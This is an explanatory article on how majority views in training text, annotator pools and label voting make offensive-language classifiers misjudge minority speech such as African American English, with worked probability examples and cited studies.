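# Majority-view bias in language models and the misjudging of minority speech in offensive-language detection

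## What is majority-view bias, and which majority is meant?

Majority-view bias is a language model's tendency to reproduce the judgement or usage most common in its training text, labels or ratings, and to treat others as errors. It has practical consequences in offensive-language detection, the automatic labelling of text as offensive, toxic, abusive or hateful, because websites and AI companies act on the labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The service scored "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6%.

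The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many, though not all, Black Americans and by some other people. Some speakers use many of its features and others use few, according to ORAAL's *What is African American Language?*, a University of Oregon guide. The word "ass" has a grammatical function in AAE. *VALUE* (2022), a paper on how language software copes with dialect, cites "I divorced his ass", where "his ass" works as a pronoun, and warns that software may mistake the construction for obscenity. Related uses have their own rules. A speaker can say "a cold-ass day" but not "this finished-ass project", because the adjective must describe a quality that comes in degrees.

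These two sentences show that such an error can happen, but not how often, and their scores date from 2019 or earlier. Sap and colleagues based the claim that AAE speakers hear both sentences as harmless on the linguist Arthur Spears's 1998 account, not on a survey of speakers. Still, the gap between 95% and 6% is large enough to need explaining.

### How a score becomes a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Traditionally, developers collect thousands of examples, have people label them, and train the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the policy behind the labels and has to infer one from what the unsafe examples have in common. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, similarly described its toxicity model as scoring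 a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic. Those people judged the comments without information about the writer. If most of the comments containing "ass" were insults, the word becomes strong evidence of toxicity, and even a harmless remark containing it, such as one about seeing someone yesterday, scores like an insult.

Perspective's score is the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. In the usual example, "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, which means that about eight in ten readers would find it toxic. The 95% score for the AAE sentence is therefore a prediction that nineteen in twenty readers would object to it. That prediction might be right for some groups of readers, so it matters whose reactions the labels record.

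A site then needs a threshold. Coral, which made comment software for news organisations, set its default at 0.8. According to Coral, the software warned commenters who scored above that and let them rewrite the comment. If the new version still scored too high, it stayed off the page until a moderator had looked at it. Researchers who count toxic posts often use a lower threshold, between 0.5 and 0.7. Any of these thresholds would flag only one of the two sentences.

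Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Newer systems increasingly rely on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict text, then trained further to follow instructions. A guard model is a language model adapted to judge whether text breaks a safety or content policy. Some guards check what a user asks a chatbot, some check the answer, and many do both. gpt-oss-safeguard also takes the policy as input, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

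That removes one way annotators' habits enter a system, but others remain. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. A policy against obscene language also does not determine whether "his ass" is obscene. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the policy-reading model.

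### Toxic, offensive, hateful

Scores make the labels look more settled than they are. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a conversation. Offensive language is strongly impolite or rude and may include profanity. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, describes abusive language as having a stronger element of intent and places hate speech within both offensive and abusive language. Hate speech targets people for their race, religion, sex or another such characteristic.

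Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, reject that nesting. They argue that offence is a reader's reaction, while hate depends on what a statement does within a culture. "Women need to be protected" may express a stereotype even if it offends no reader. The distinction affects what a vote can settle. Three people who disagree about whether a comment offends them can all be right, but if they are asked whether it contains a racist stereotype, two of them may miss one that is there.

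Datasets often blur the distinction between hate speech and offensive language, or draw it differently. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) describes a scheme that reserves "hate speech" for threats and incitement to violence and classes humiliation and discrimination as "offensive language". The United Nations definition that Cercas Curry and colleagues cite would count discriminatory language about a group as hate. The same comment can therefore have different labels in two datasets, and models trained on them will disagree. Under some definitions, a single word can also rule out a label. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, includes a prompt telling models that neutral text contains no "bad language". Anyone who follows that rule and counts "ass" as a bad word cannot label the AAE sentence neutral.

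### Annotators, votes and errors

Annotators are people who label the examples used to train or test a model. When they disagree, the standard solution is majority vote, which gives each text the label that most of its annotators chose. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) point out in *What Majority Labels Hide* that a comment two of three annotators call sexist gets the same label as one that all three call sexist. A model whose answer matches the dissenting annotator's is then counted as wrong. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, object that majority vote presents a contested judgement as ground truth.

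One alternative is a soft label, which keeps the share of annotators who chose each label, so the model's target for this comment is two thirds sexist and one third not. Another is a perspectivist model, which predicts the labels of individual annotators or groups and so preserves who disagreed as well as how many.

A false positive is a harmless text that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. A false negative is an offensive text that the system lets through. Developers trade one error against the other, since a stricter filter catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on its guard models, locates the difficulty at the boundary between safe and unsafe text, where the same vocabulary appears in threats and in journalism or victim support. Across seven benchmarks, the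 smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of unsafe ones.

Both figures assume that the benchmark labels are correct. The HaloGuard developers reviewed the remaining failures and judged most of the apparent misses to be mislabelled test items. They may well be right, but an error rate depends on the labels, and people often dispute the labels in offensive-language detection.

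### Three meanings of "minority"

In everyday and political use, a minority is a social group with less power than the dominant one. It is usually also smaller, but not always. Under apartheid, Black South Africans were a minority in this sense even though they far outnumbered white South Africans.

A minority view is a judgement held by the smaller number of the people asked, whatever social group they belong to. The outvoted annotator may be the only Black woman on the panel, a white man with unusual taste, or someone who misread the post, and readers cannot tell which from a two-to-one split alone.

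Engineers also use "minority class" to mean a category with few examples in the data. Of the 24,783 tweets in one dataset that Sap and colleagues examined, annotators had labelled 1,430 as hate speech, just under 6%. Only 17% were harmless, because the dataset's creators had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech. In an ordinary stream of comments, most would be harmless. How rare a class is therefore depends partly on how the data was collected. A model can also get better at identifying the minority class without treating any minority group better.

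These meanings sometimes overlap. When the only annotators who recognise a coded insult belong to a small group, their group, their opinion and the label they chose may all be minorities. But evidence about one kind of minority is not necessarily evidence about the others.

### Three majorities

"The majority" is also ambiguous. It can mean most people in a population, the people who wrote most of the text online, or most of the annotators who labeled an example. A model is trained on the text and the labels and has no direct access to the population.

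Suppose that 55% of a country's people find a phrase harmless and 45% find it offensive. The 45% post twice as much per person, so they write about 62% of the comments a language model learns from. They are also more interested in paid online tasks and make up 60% of the annotator pool. A developer draws three annotators at random and takes a majority vote. The chance that they label the phrase offensive is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. For three people drawn at random from the whole country, the chance would be about 43%. A model trained on this text and these labels will probably learn that the phrase is offensive, although most people in the country find it harmless.

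Real samples also differ from the wider population, as in the invented country. ECNL (2025), a civil-society organisation, warns that generative models often overrepresent white, Western, male, heterosexual and cisgender people. White Western men are a small share of humanity, so any majority these models reflect is not the world's majority.

Annotator panels can be unbalanced in ways that are directly relevant to what they judge. Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects to judge sexism against women. Each panel had two men and one woman, aged 20 to 31, so the men could outvote the woman on any comment, although women are about half of the population. Majority labels alone would hide when this happened, but the researchers kept every individual label, so readers of the data can check.

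*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that crowd workers also tend to be young. A majority vote among them can override older adults' views on remarks about ageing. The effect on flagging is hard to predict. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues) reports a survey of 17,280 people in which young adults were more likely than others to call a random online comment toxic. A young panel may therefore flag comments that most of the public would let pass.

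### Two harms

Majority-view bias can hurt minority groups in two ways, which Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, call over-moderation and under-moderation.

Over-moderation is a false positive, in which the system flags harmless speech. The AAE sentence is one example. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves for solidarity or pride, can also be flagged because they are spelled the same as the insult. So can counterspeech, which often repeats the words of the hate it answers. People whose ordinary speech keeps setting off a filter may post less or leave.

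Under-moderation is a false negative, in which the system misses abuse that its targets recognise. The abuse may be a stereotype or a sarcastic remark that contains no slur. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) point out that the group under attack may be a small fraction of the annotators, so the vote goes to people with less at stake and often less knowledge of what the remark means. They would give more weight to in-group annotators, who belong to the group whose speech is being judged or the group being targeted. Cercas Curry and colleagues agree that such a minority should not count as just another dissenting opinion, but add that belonging to the targeted group does not guarantee that someone will recognise the abuse.

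The same people can suffer both harms. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services and found that all five missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and also over-flagged content related to that group. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors. Sap and colleagues recorded a Perspective score of 0.95 for "I saw his ass yesterday". A site that set its threshold high enough to allow that sentence would also have allowed "You are an idiot", which scored 0.8.

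## How does training text come to favour majority speech?

A language model learns much of what it knows during pretraining, the first stage of its training, before any annotator labels anything. It learns from documents that come mostly from the web. Training lowers the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Each token counts about the same, so a dialect that appears in one document in a thousand has little influence on what the model learns.

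### Who wrote the web

Training text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google researchers filtered its April 2019 snapshot to make C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sampled 175,000 of C4's web addresses and found that just over half led to servers in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may well rent server space in Virginia.

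Americans do not contribute equally either. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines who writes the sources that developers value most. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. Reddit users in 2016 were 71% male, and most were under 30. OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit users' tastes influenced what it included. In an open copy of that corpus, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents.

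To estimate how much of C4 is AAE, Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier built from 60 million tweets and US census data. It assigned 97.8% of the documents to white-aligned English and 0.07% to AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on 12 open corpora, several of them recent. AAE made up 0.007% of one corpus, RedPajama, and 0.18% of its lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2.

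These percentages are uncertain. Three native AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked C4 texts that the classifier had flagged. They found AAE features in 45% of the texts rated 50 to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of AAE could therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also misses a lot of AAE, which can't be measured by checking only flagged texts.

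Some of the AAE in C4 is also a poor sample of how people talk. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. One was an advertisement that urged readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the documents the classifier flagged overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on AAE mainly from lyrics may associate it with swearing.

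### Whose writing passes as good

Developers rarely use a web crawl unfiltered. A quality filter is a classifier that keeps pages resembling text the developers already consider good. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from its published description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages from random pages in Common Crawl, then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

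Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high or where the school was four times as large. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a larger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Students at wealthier schools may simply write more about national politics, but a filter would still discard the other students' articles.

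The scores had little to do with accuracy, since articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. Developers still have a practical reason to keep such filters. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on differently filtered text and found that quality filtering improved most kinds of question answering by 1 to 6%, even though it left less training text.

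Quality filtering does not always disadvantage the less powerful group. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of well-known people that each removed. A quality filter modelled on the Reddit-linked pages removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. These figures concern the people written about rather than the writers, who were the subject of the school study, and a filter can treat the two differently.

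### One bad word

A blocklist is a cruder filter. The C4 dataset excludes every document containing any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which programmers first compiled to keep such words out of search suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter would remove an article on sex discrimination law as well as pornography.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the removed documents and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list removed 42% of the documents classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned. Among documents containing identity words, those with words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The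 researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

The 42% figure depends on the dialect classifier, and many of the documents it labelled as AAE are probably something else. Counts by Deas and colleagues, who used the same classifier, imply a loss of 37%. Even so, a sixfold or sevenfold gap is hard to explain by misclassification alone, given that the list contains a reclaimed slur common in AAE.

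C4 contains so little AAE mainly because the crawl already contained little of it. Without the blocklist, AAE's share would have been 0.11% instead of 0.07%.

### Filtering for toxicity

Some developers replaced the word list with a toxicity classifier, often Perspective API. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects a model. They scored C4 with Perspective, deleted documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

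Even without this filtering, the model predicted AAE tweets poorly. Its loss was 5.53 per token, against 4.77 for white-aligned tweets, so on average it gave the correct next token in AAE tweets less than half as much probability. Filtering raised the loss for both and widened the gap. It also created new gaps. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women.

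Human raters found the filtered models' writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as before filtering, with differences of at most 4%. However, they judged continuations of general web text, so the result does not measure how well the models continued African American English (AAE).

Filtering can also weaken offensive-language detection, because a model that has seen little abuse has fewer examples from which to learn to recognise it. A toxicity detector built on the most heavily filtered model scored 0.73 on a standard accuracy measure (F1, where 1 is perfect), down from 0.78. Longpre and colleagues found the same trade-off after further training on labelled abuse. Their most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. The best detectors were built on models pretrained on text with the *least* toxic documents removed.

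Newer filters seem to share the dialect problem, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the texts tested may not have been AAE. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 gave lower scores to AAE than to white mainstream English. The dialect classifier had rated the AAE texts at least 80% likely to be AAE, but annotators had confirmed AAE features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts rated that highly, so some of the low scores may have gone to lists of rappers' names. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real AAE conversations higher than AAE tweets and lyrics. Since such transcripts are scarce online, the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, which fits the C4 figures.

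### Are the old filters still in use?

Outsiders can only partly tell how companies filter their training text. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, the newest from 2024. Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the open model OLMo all used toxicity classifiers, though Gemma's report described its filtering only briefly. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention filtering for harmful content. Developers disclose less than they did when C4 was released. Outsiders could check how C4 was filtered because both the filtered and unfiltered versions are public.

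Old filters also affect new models when developers reuse filtered data. Some later corpora include C4, so a model can inherit the effects of the 2019 blocklist even if its developers never use one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining text. The API's closure will stop new filtering, but it will not restore the text already removed.

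Recent models still favour standard English, as would be expected if their training text contained little AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports tests of six open models on AAE tweets and standard English versions of the same tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, all six leaned towards standard English even after AAE text. Another language model wrote the standard English versions, and machine-written text may be easier for models to predict than tweets in any dialect, which would exaggerate the preference. The study also does not show that the preference comes from pretraining. All six models were later trained to follow instructions, which could have contributed to it.

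### Detoxifying a finished model

Developers can also try to make a model less toxic after pretraining. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four methods on GPT-2. One continued training on comments labelled harmless, two steered which words the model produced, and the last generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic.

The researchers measured how much detoxification raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. One steering method, PPLM, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. With the other, GeDi, stronger detoxification greatly widened the dialect gap. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets,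 and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. The 400-fold gap is weak evidence about ordinary use, because GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite and the researchers ran their main comparison at a hundredth of that strength.

Crowdworkers noticed the difference too when they compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the tweet was in AAE. The workers preferred GeDi's output for staying on topic only half as often after AAE as after white-aligned English. Some of the general decline probably came from training on website comments and testing on tweets, but that does not explain why the decline was larger for AAE.

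Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity-labelled comments that all four methods learned from. In such data, AAE and the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in text labelled toxic. The two causes are annotators who do not know AAE and the way researchers find the examples.

### How a word becomes evidence of abuse

Because abuse is rare, many researchers build datasets by searching for posts that contain known slurs. This changes how often other words appear in abusive posts. Suppose that 1,000 posts on a site contain the word "gay", and 50 of them are abusive. Of the abusive posts, 40 also contain a listed slur, while only 10 of the 950 harmless ones do, perhaps because they quote an attack. A search for slurs returns the 40 abusive posts and the 10 harmless ones, so 80% of the posts with "gay" in the dataset are abusive, compared with 5% on the site. The search also misses the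 ten abusive posts without a slur, so a model trained on the results gets no examples of that kind of abuse.

The same thing can happen without a keyword search if people often use a group's name as an insult. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied this at Jigsaw in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, using a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". Slides from a Jigsaw talk at the Data Council technology conference show scores of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a plain definition of a Muslim.

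The cause was that "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, which came from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that also holds for the training data, about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The same calculation gives about 6% for "heterosexual". If the only information about a comment were that it contained "gay", predicting that it was toxic would be right more often than wrong. "I am a gay man" contains little other evidence, and it is short, as toxic comments in this dataset tended to be.

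Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples instead of removing toxic ones. They took 4,620 passages containing the most affected identity words from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring each word's toxic share down to the average for comments of similar length. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, so nobody had to label the passages. When they checked 1,000 of them, 99.5% were harmless. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages.

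They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am gay" and "I hate all Muslims", built by inserting identity words into templates. For each word *t* they took the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, and added up the gaps:

Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

A model that treated every word alike would score zero. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. The targeted passages therefore caused the drop, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The drop was only 29%, however, so most of the unevenness remained.

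Templates are also easier to balance than real conversation. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) later introduced a large test set of real comments, labelled for the identities they mention. The remedy also works only for words that someone has listed. Adding Wikipedia articles could teach the classifier that "gay" is often harmless, because Wikipedia uses the word that way. But the articles are not written in AAE, so adding more of them would not teach the classifier that "his ass" is often harmless too.

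## What does majority voting do to minority judgements?

Collecting more AAE text would not be enough to teach a classifier that "his ass" is often harmless, because people also have to label the text, and most of them may not speak AAE. When annotators disagree, dataset creators usually keep a single label. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 48 used a simple majority to settle disagreements, 27 used extra annotators, eight used meetings, and nine discarded the disputed examples.

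If a text has a correct label and each annotator is more likely than not to choose it, a majority vote of several annotators is more reliable than one annotator's label. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives a formula by which three annotators who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. The same formula shows that if each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, every extra pair of annotators makes the majority less likely to be correct. The marquis de Condorcet proved both results for juries in 1785.

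People asked to judge whether language is offensive may be mostly right about one group's speech and mostly wrong about another's. A worked example shows what majority voting does in that case.

### Five votes

Suppose that a group makes up 13% of the annotator pool, which is about the share of Black people in the US population, and that five annotators drawn at random judge each text. The chance that none of the five belongs to the group is 0.87⁵, or 49.8%. The chance that at least three do is

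10 × 0.13³ × 0.87² + 5 × 0.13⁴ × 0.87 + 0.13⁵ = 0.018

The group can therefore outvote everyone else on about 1.8% of texts. On half of all texts it has no vote at all.

This matters only where the group judges differently. Take a coded insult that 70% of the group and 20% of the other annotators find offensive. The pooled rate, meaning the chance that a randomly drawn annotator finds it offensive, is

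*p* = 0.13 × 0.7 + 0.87 × 0.2 = 0.265

The chance that at least three of five annotators find it offensive is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

which comes to 12%. If all five annotators had come from the group, it would have been 84%.

A single in-group annotator does not change this much. The majority of a five-person panel labels the insult offensive 6% of the time when nobody on the panel belongs to the group, 13% when one person does, and 28% when two do.

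Majority voting can also make the opposite error and label harmless speech offensive. Suppose that 20% of the group and 60% of the others object to a harmless in-group remark. The pooled rate is 0.13 × 0.2 + 0.87 × 0.6, or 54.8%, so a majority of five annotators would label the remark offensive 59% of the time. If all five came from the group, that would happen 6% of the time.

A larger share of the pool would help the group, but the share it needs depends on how the other annotators vote. They are fairly evenly split on the in-group remark, so the pooled rate falls to 50% once the group makes up a quarter of the pool. Most of them see nothing wrong with the coded insult, so the group would have to make up 60% of the pool before the insult had an even chance of being labelled offensive. Recruiting annotators in proportion to the population would not correct either label, because the group's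 13% share in this example is already proportional.

### Adding annotators

A developer who distrusts five votes might pay for more. If the extra annotators come from the same pool, both errors become more certain.

| Annotators per text | Coded insult labelled offensive | In-group remark labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 12.0% | 58.9% |
| 11 | 4.5% | 62.8% |
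| 25 | 0.6% | 68.6% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 83.4% |

With one annotator per text, the group's view of the insult gets into the data about a quarter of the time, by chance. With 25 annotators it almost never does, because the majority vote of a larger panel more reliably matches the majority opinion of the pool.

Checks on label quality can miss this. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues had ten people rate each of 200 comments. Ratings beyond the fifth added little, so they chose five per comment, which was a sensible way to save money. But the pilot shows only that five ratings come close to the average of the people recruited, so a group of raters who misread the coded insult would pass the same test.

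The number of annotators also affects how confident the trained model is. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves that, under simplified conditions, a model trained on majority labels is miscalibrated, meaning that its scores are closer to 0 or 100% than the real rates are. The exaggeration grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. In the example, a model trained on 25-person majorities would score the insult at about 0.6% and the remark at about 69%, although 26.5% of the pool object to the insult and 54.8% to the remark.

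Their analysis also gives majority voting some support. Training on every individual label works better when the model of annotator behaviour is correct, but majority labels are more robust to errors in that model. However, the proof assumes that all annotators share one underlying judgement and differ only through random error. That may be true of people sorting photographs, but it excludes two groups who read the same remark differently.

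### Soft labels and the threshold

A soft label records that a quarter of annotators objected instead of discarding their votes. Whether this changes any decision depends on what the model learns from the label and how the developer uses the model's score.

Models usually learn from soft labels by minimising cross-entropy. If *s* is the share of annotators who call a text offensive and *q* is the model's predicted probability, the loss is

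−*s* ln *q* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *q*)

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the slope of this loss as *q* − *s*, measured against the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Training therefore lowers the prediction *q* when it is above the annotators' share *s* and raises it when it is below, until the two are equal. With five annotators, the share for any one text can only be a multiple of 20%, but over many similar texts the shares average to the pooled rate. A model that learns perfectly therefore scores the coded insult at 26.5% and the in-group remark at 54.8%.

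Those scores accurately describe the pool. But if a site flags everything above 0.5, it lets the insult through and removes the remark. Five-person votes let the insult through 88% of the time and removed the remark 59% of the time, while the soft-label model makes both decisions every time. Soft labels followed by a 0.5 threshold give the same result as a vote with an unlimited number of annotators.

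No other threshold classifies both texts correctly, because the insult scores lower than the remark. A site could use the soft score to send everything between 0.2 and 0.6 to human moderators, but they would need knowledge that the annotators lacked.

The score also doesn't show the divide between the groups. The insult would still score 26.5% if everyone in the pool, in the group or not, had a 26.5% chance of objecting. A perspectivist model can distinguish these cases, as long as the dataset keeps each annotator's labels.

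In experiments, soft labels have improved models' predicted probabilities more than their decisions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures with many human labels each. Replacing majority labels with soft ones cut the calibration error from 0.070 to 0.019, while accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that, across three datasets of images and text, soft labels reduced the average divergence between the models' predictions and the share of annotators who chose each label by 32%, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. Both results support using soft labels, but neither shows that a minority's judgement prevails more often.

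### Whose judgement does the label match?

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". The arithmetic shows how that could happen, but it happens in practice only if few annotators belong to a given group and they judge some texts differently from the other annotators.

Some datasets have few minority annotators. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports that 85.7% of its annotators were White and 2.7% were Black. If five of them were drawn at random to label each text, 87% of texts would have no Black annotator, and Black annotators would hold a majority on about one text in 5,000. The same calculation is impossible for 78 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, because those datasets report nothing about who the annotators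 were.

Evidence of different judgements is weaker. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains about 50,000 comments, each rated by roughly four annotators. White annotators supplied about three quarters of the corpus ratings analysed in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026). Their average hate-speech score was 0.07, against 0.03 for everyone else, on a scale where individual scores typically varied by more than two points. The two groups were therefore almost equally strict on average. They could still disagree sharply about particular comments, since disagreements in opposite directions would cancel out in an average. But a dataset full of 50-point gaps like those in the example would be surprising.

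Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested more directly whose views majority voting preserves. In three datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they measured how well each annotator's labels agreed with the majority labels on the same texts. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 annotators in the sentiment dataset also scored below 0.3.

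Only the sentiment dataset recorded who the annotators were. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03). Differences between men and women, and between conservatives, moderates and liberals, were not significant.

This is the most direct evidence that aggregate labels fit some racial groups better than others, but it is modest. The gap of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.26 within each group, so many Black annotators agreed with the majority more than many White annotators did. The reported *p*-value may also be too low, because some annotators may have been counted more than once. The test's degrees of freedom imply 2,390 data points, but the dataset had 1,481 annotators.

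The result also does not concern offensive language. The study's hate-speech dataset had only 18 annotators, and the researchers did not compare racial groups in it. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the gap to the shortage of Black annotators in typical pools, which fits the arithmetic above. However, Prabhakaran and colleagues did not vary the make-up of the pool or otherwise test that explanation. A group whose members disagree more among themselves would also agree less with the majority, even if it were well represented.

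An earlier study, *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018), did use toxicity labels. It examined about 160,000 Wikipedia comments with ten annotations each. After removing 50 suspected spammers, it found that only 0.09% of the workers, or about four people, had agreed with the majority every time, though one dissent in hundreds of comments was enough to fail this test. A more useful result is that a simple classifier trained on majority labels matched 76% of majority labels but only 70% of individual ones, and worked best for people who usually sided with the majority. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because no single answer can match annotators who contradict each other.

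*The Consensus Trap* cites research in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications. On a large platform that would be many posts, although most classifications stayed the same.

### Outvoted labels for sexism

Some judgements may be outvoted because they take more care or knowledge to make. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) looked for this in two datasets about sexism. They replaced each post's majority label with the one that the *fewest* of its annotators had chosen, then compared the results. Posts whose annotators all agreed kept their label.

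The first dataset, EDOS, has 20,000 posts from Reddit and the social network Gab. Three of its 19 trained annotators judged each post, choosing among 11 types of sexism. Pandya and colleagues picked out five types they considered harder to spot and more harmful, such as threats, dehumanising remarks and backhanded compliments. These five types made up 10.9% of the majority labels and 26.1% of the minority labels. Backhanded compliments made up 0.7% of the majority labels and 3.4% of the minority labels, while condescending explanations or advice made up 0.9% and 4.6%. The five types made up 12.0% of the labels from an expert, which is much closer to the majority's share.

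One example is a joke that a woman who drove into a garage door proves women are good at stunt work. The majority label was "descriptive attack", and the minority label was "backhanded compliment". Both are types of sexism, so a moderator deciding only whether the joke was sexist would have removed it either way. The two methods differed less on that yes-or-no question, with 24.4% of posts labelled sexist by the majority method and 27.9% by the minority method.

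The jump from 10.9% to 26.1% is also partly a result of the method, because choosing the least popular label for each post tends to favour labels that are unpopular overall. If annotators sometimes clicked one of the 11 types at random, that alone would favour rare types. But Pandya and colleagues checked a sample of disputed posts and judged that 76% of those from EDOS involved a defensible reading, so carelessness probably does not explain the whole increase.

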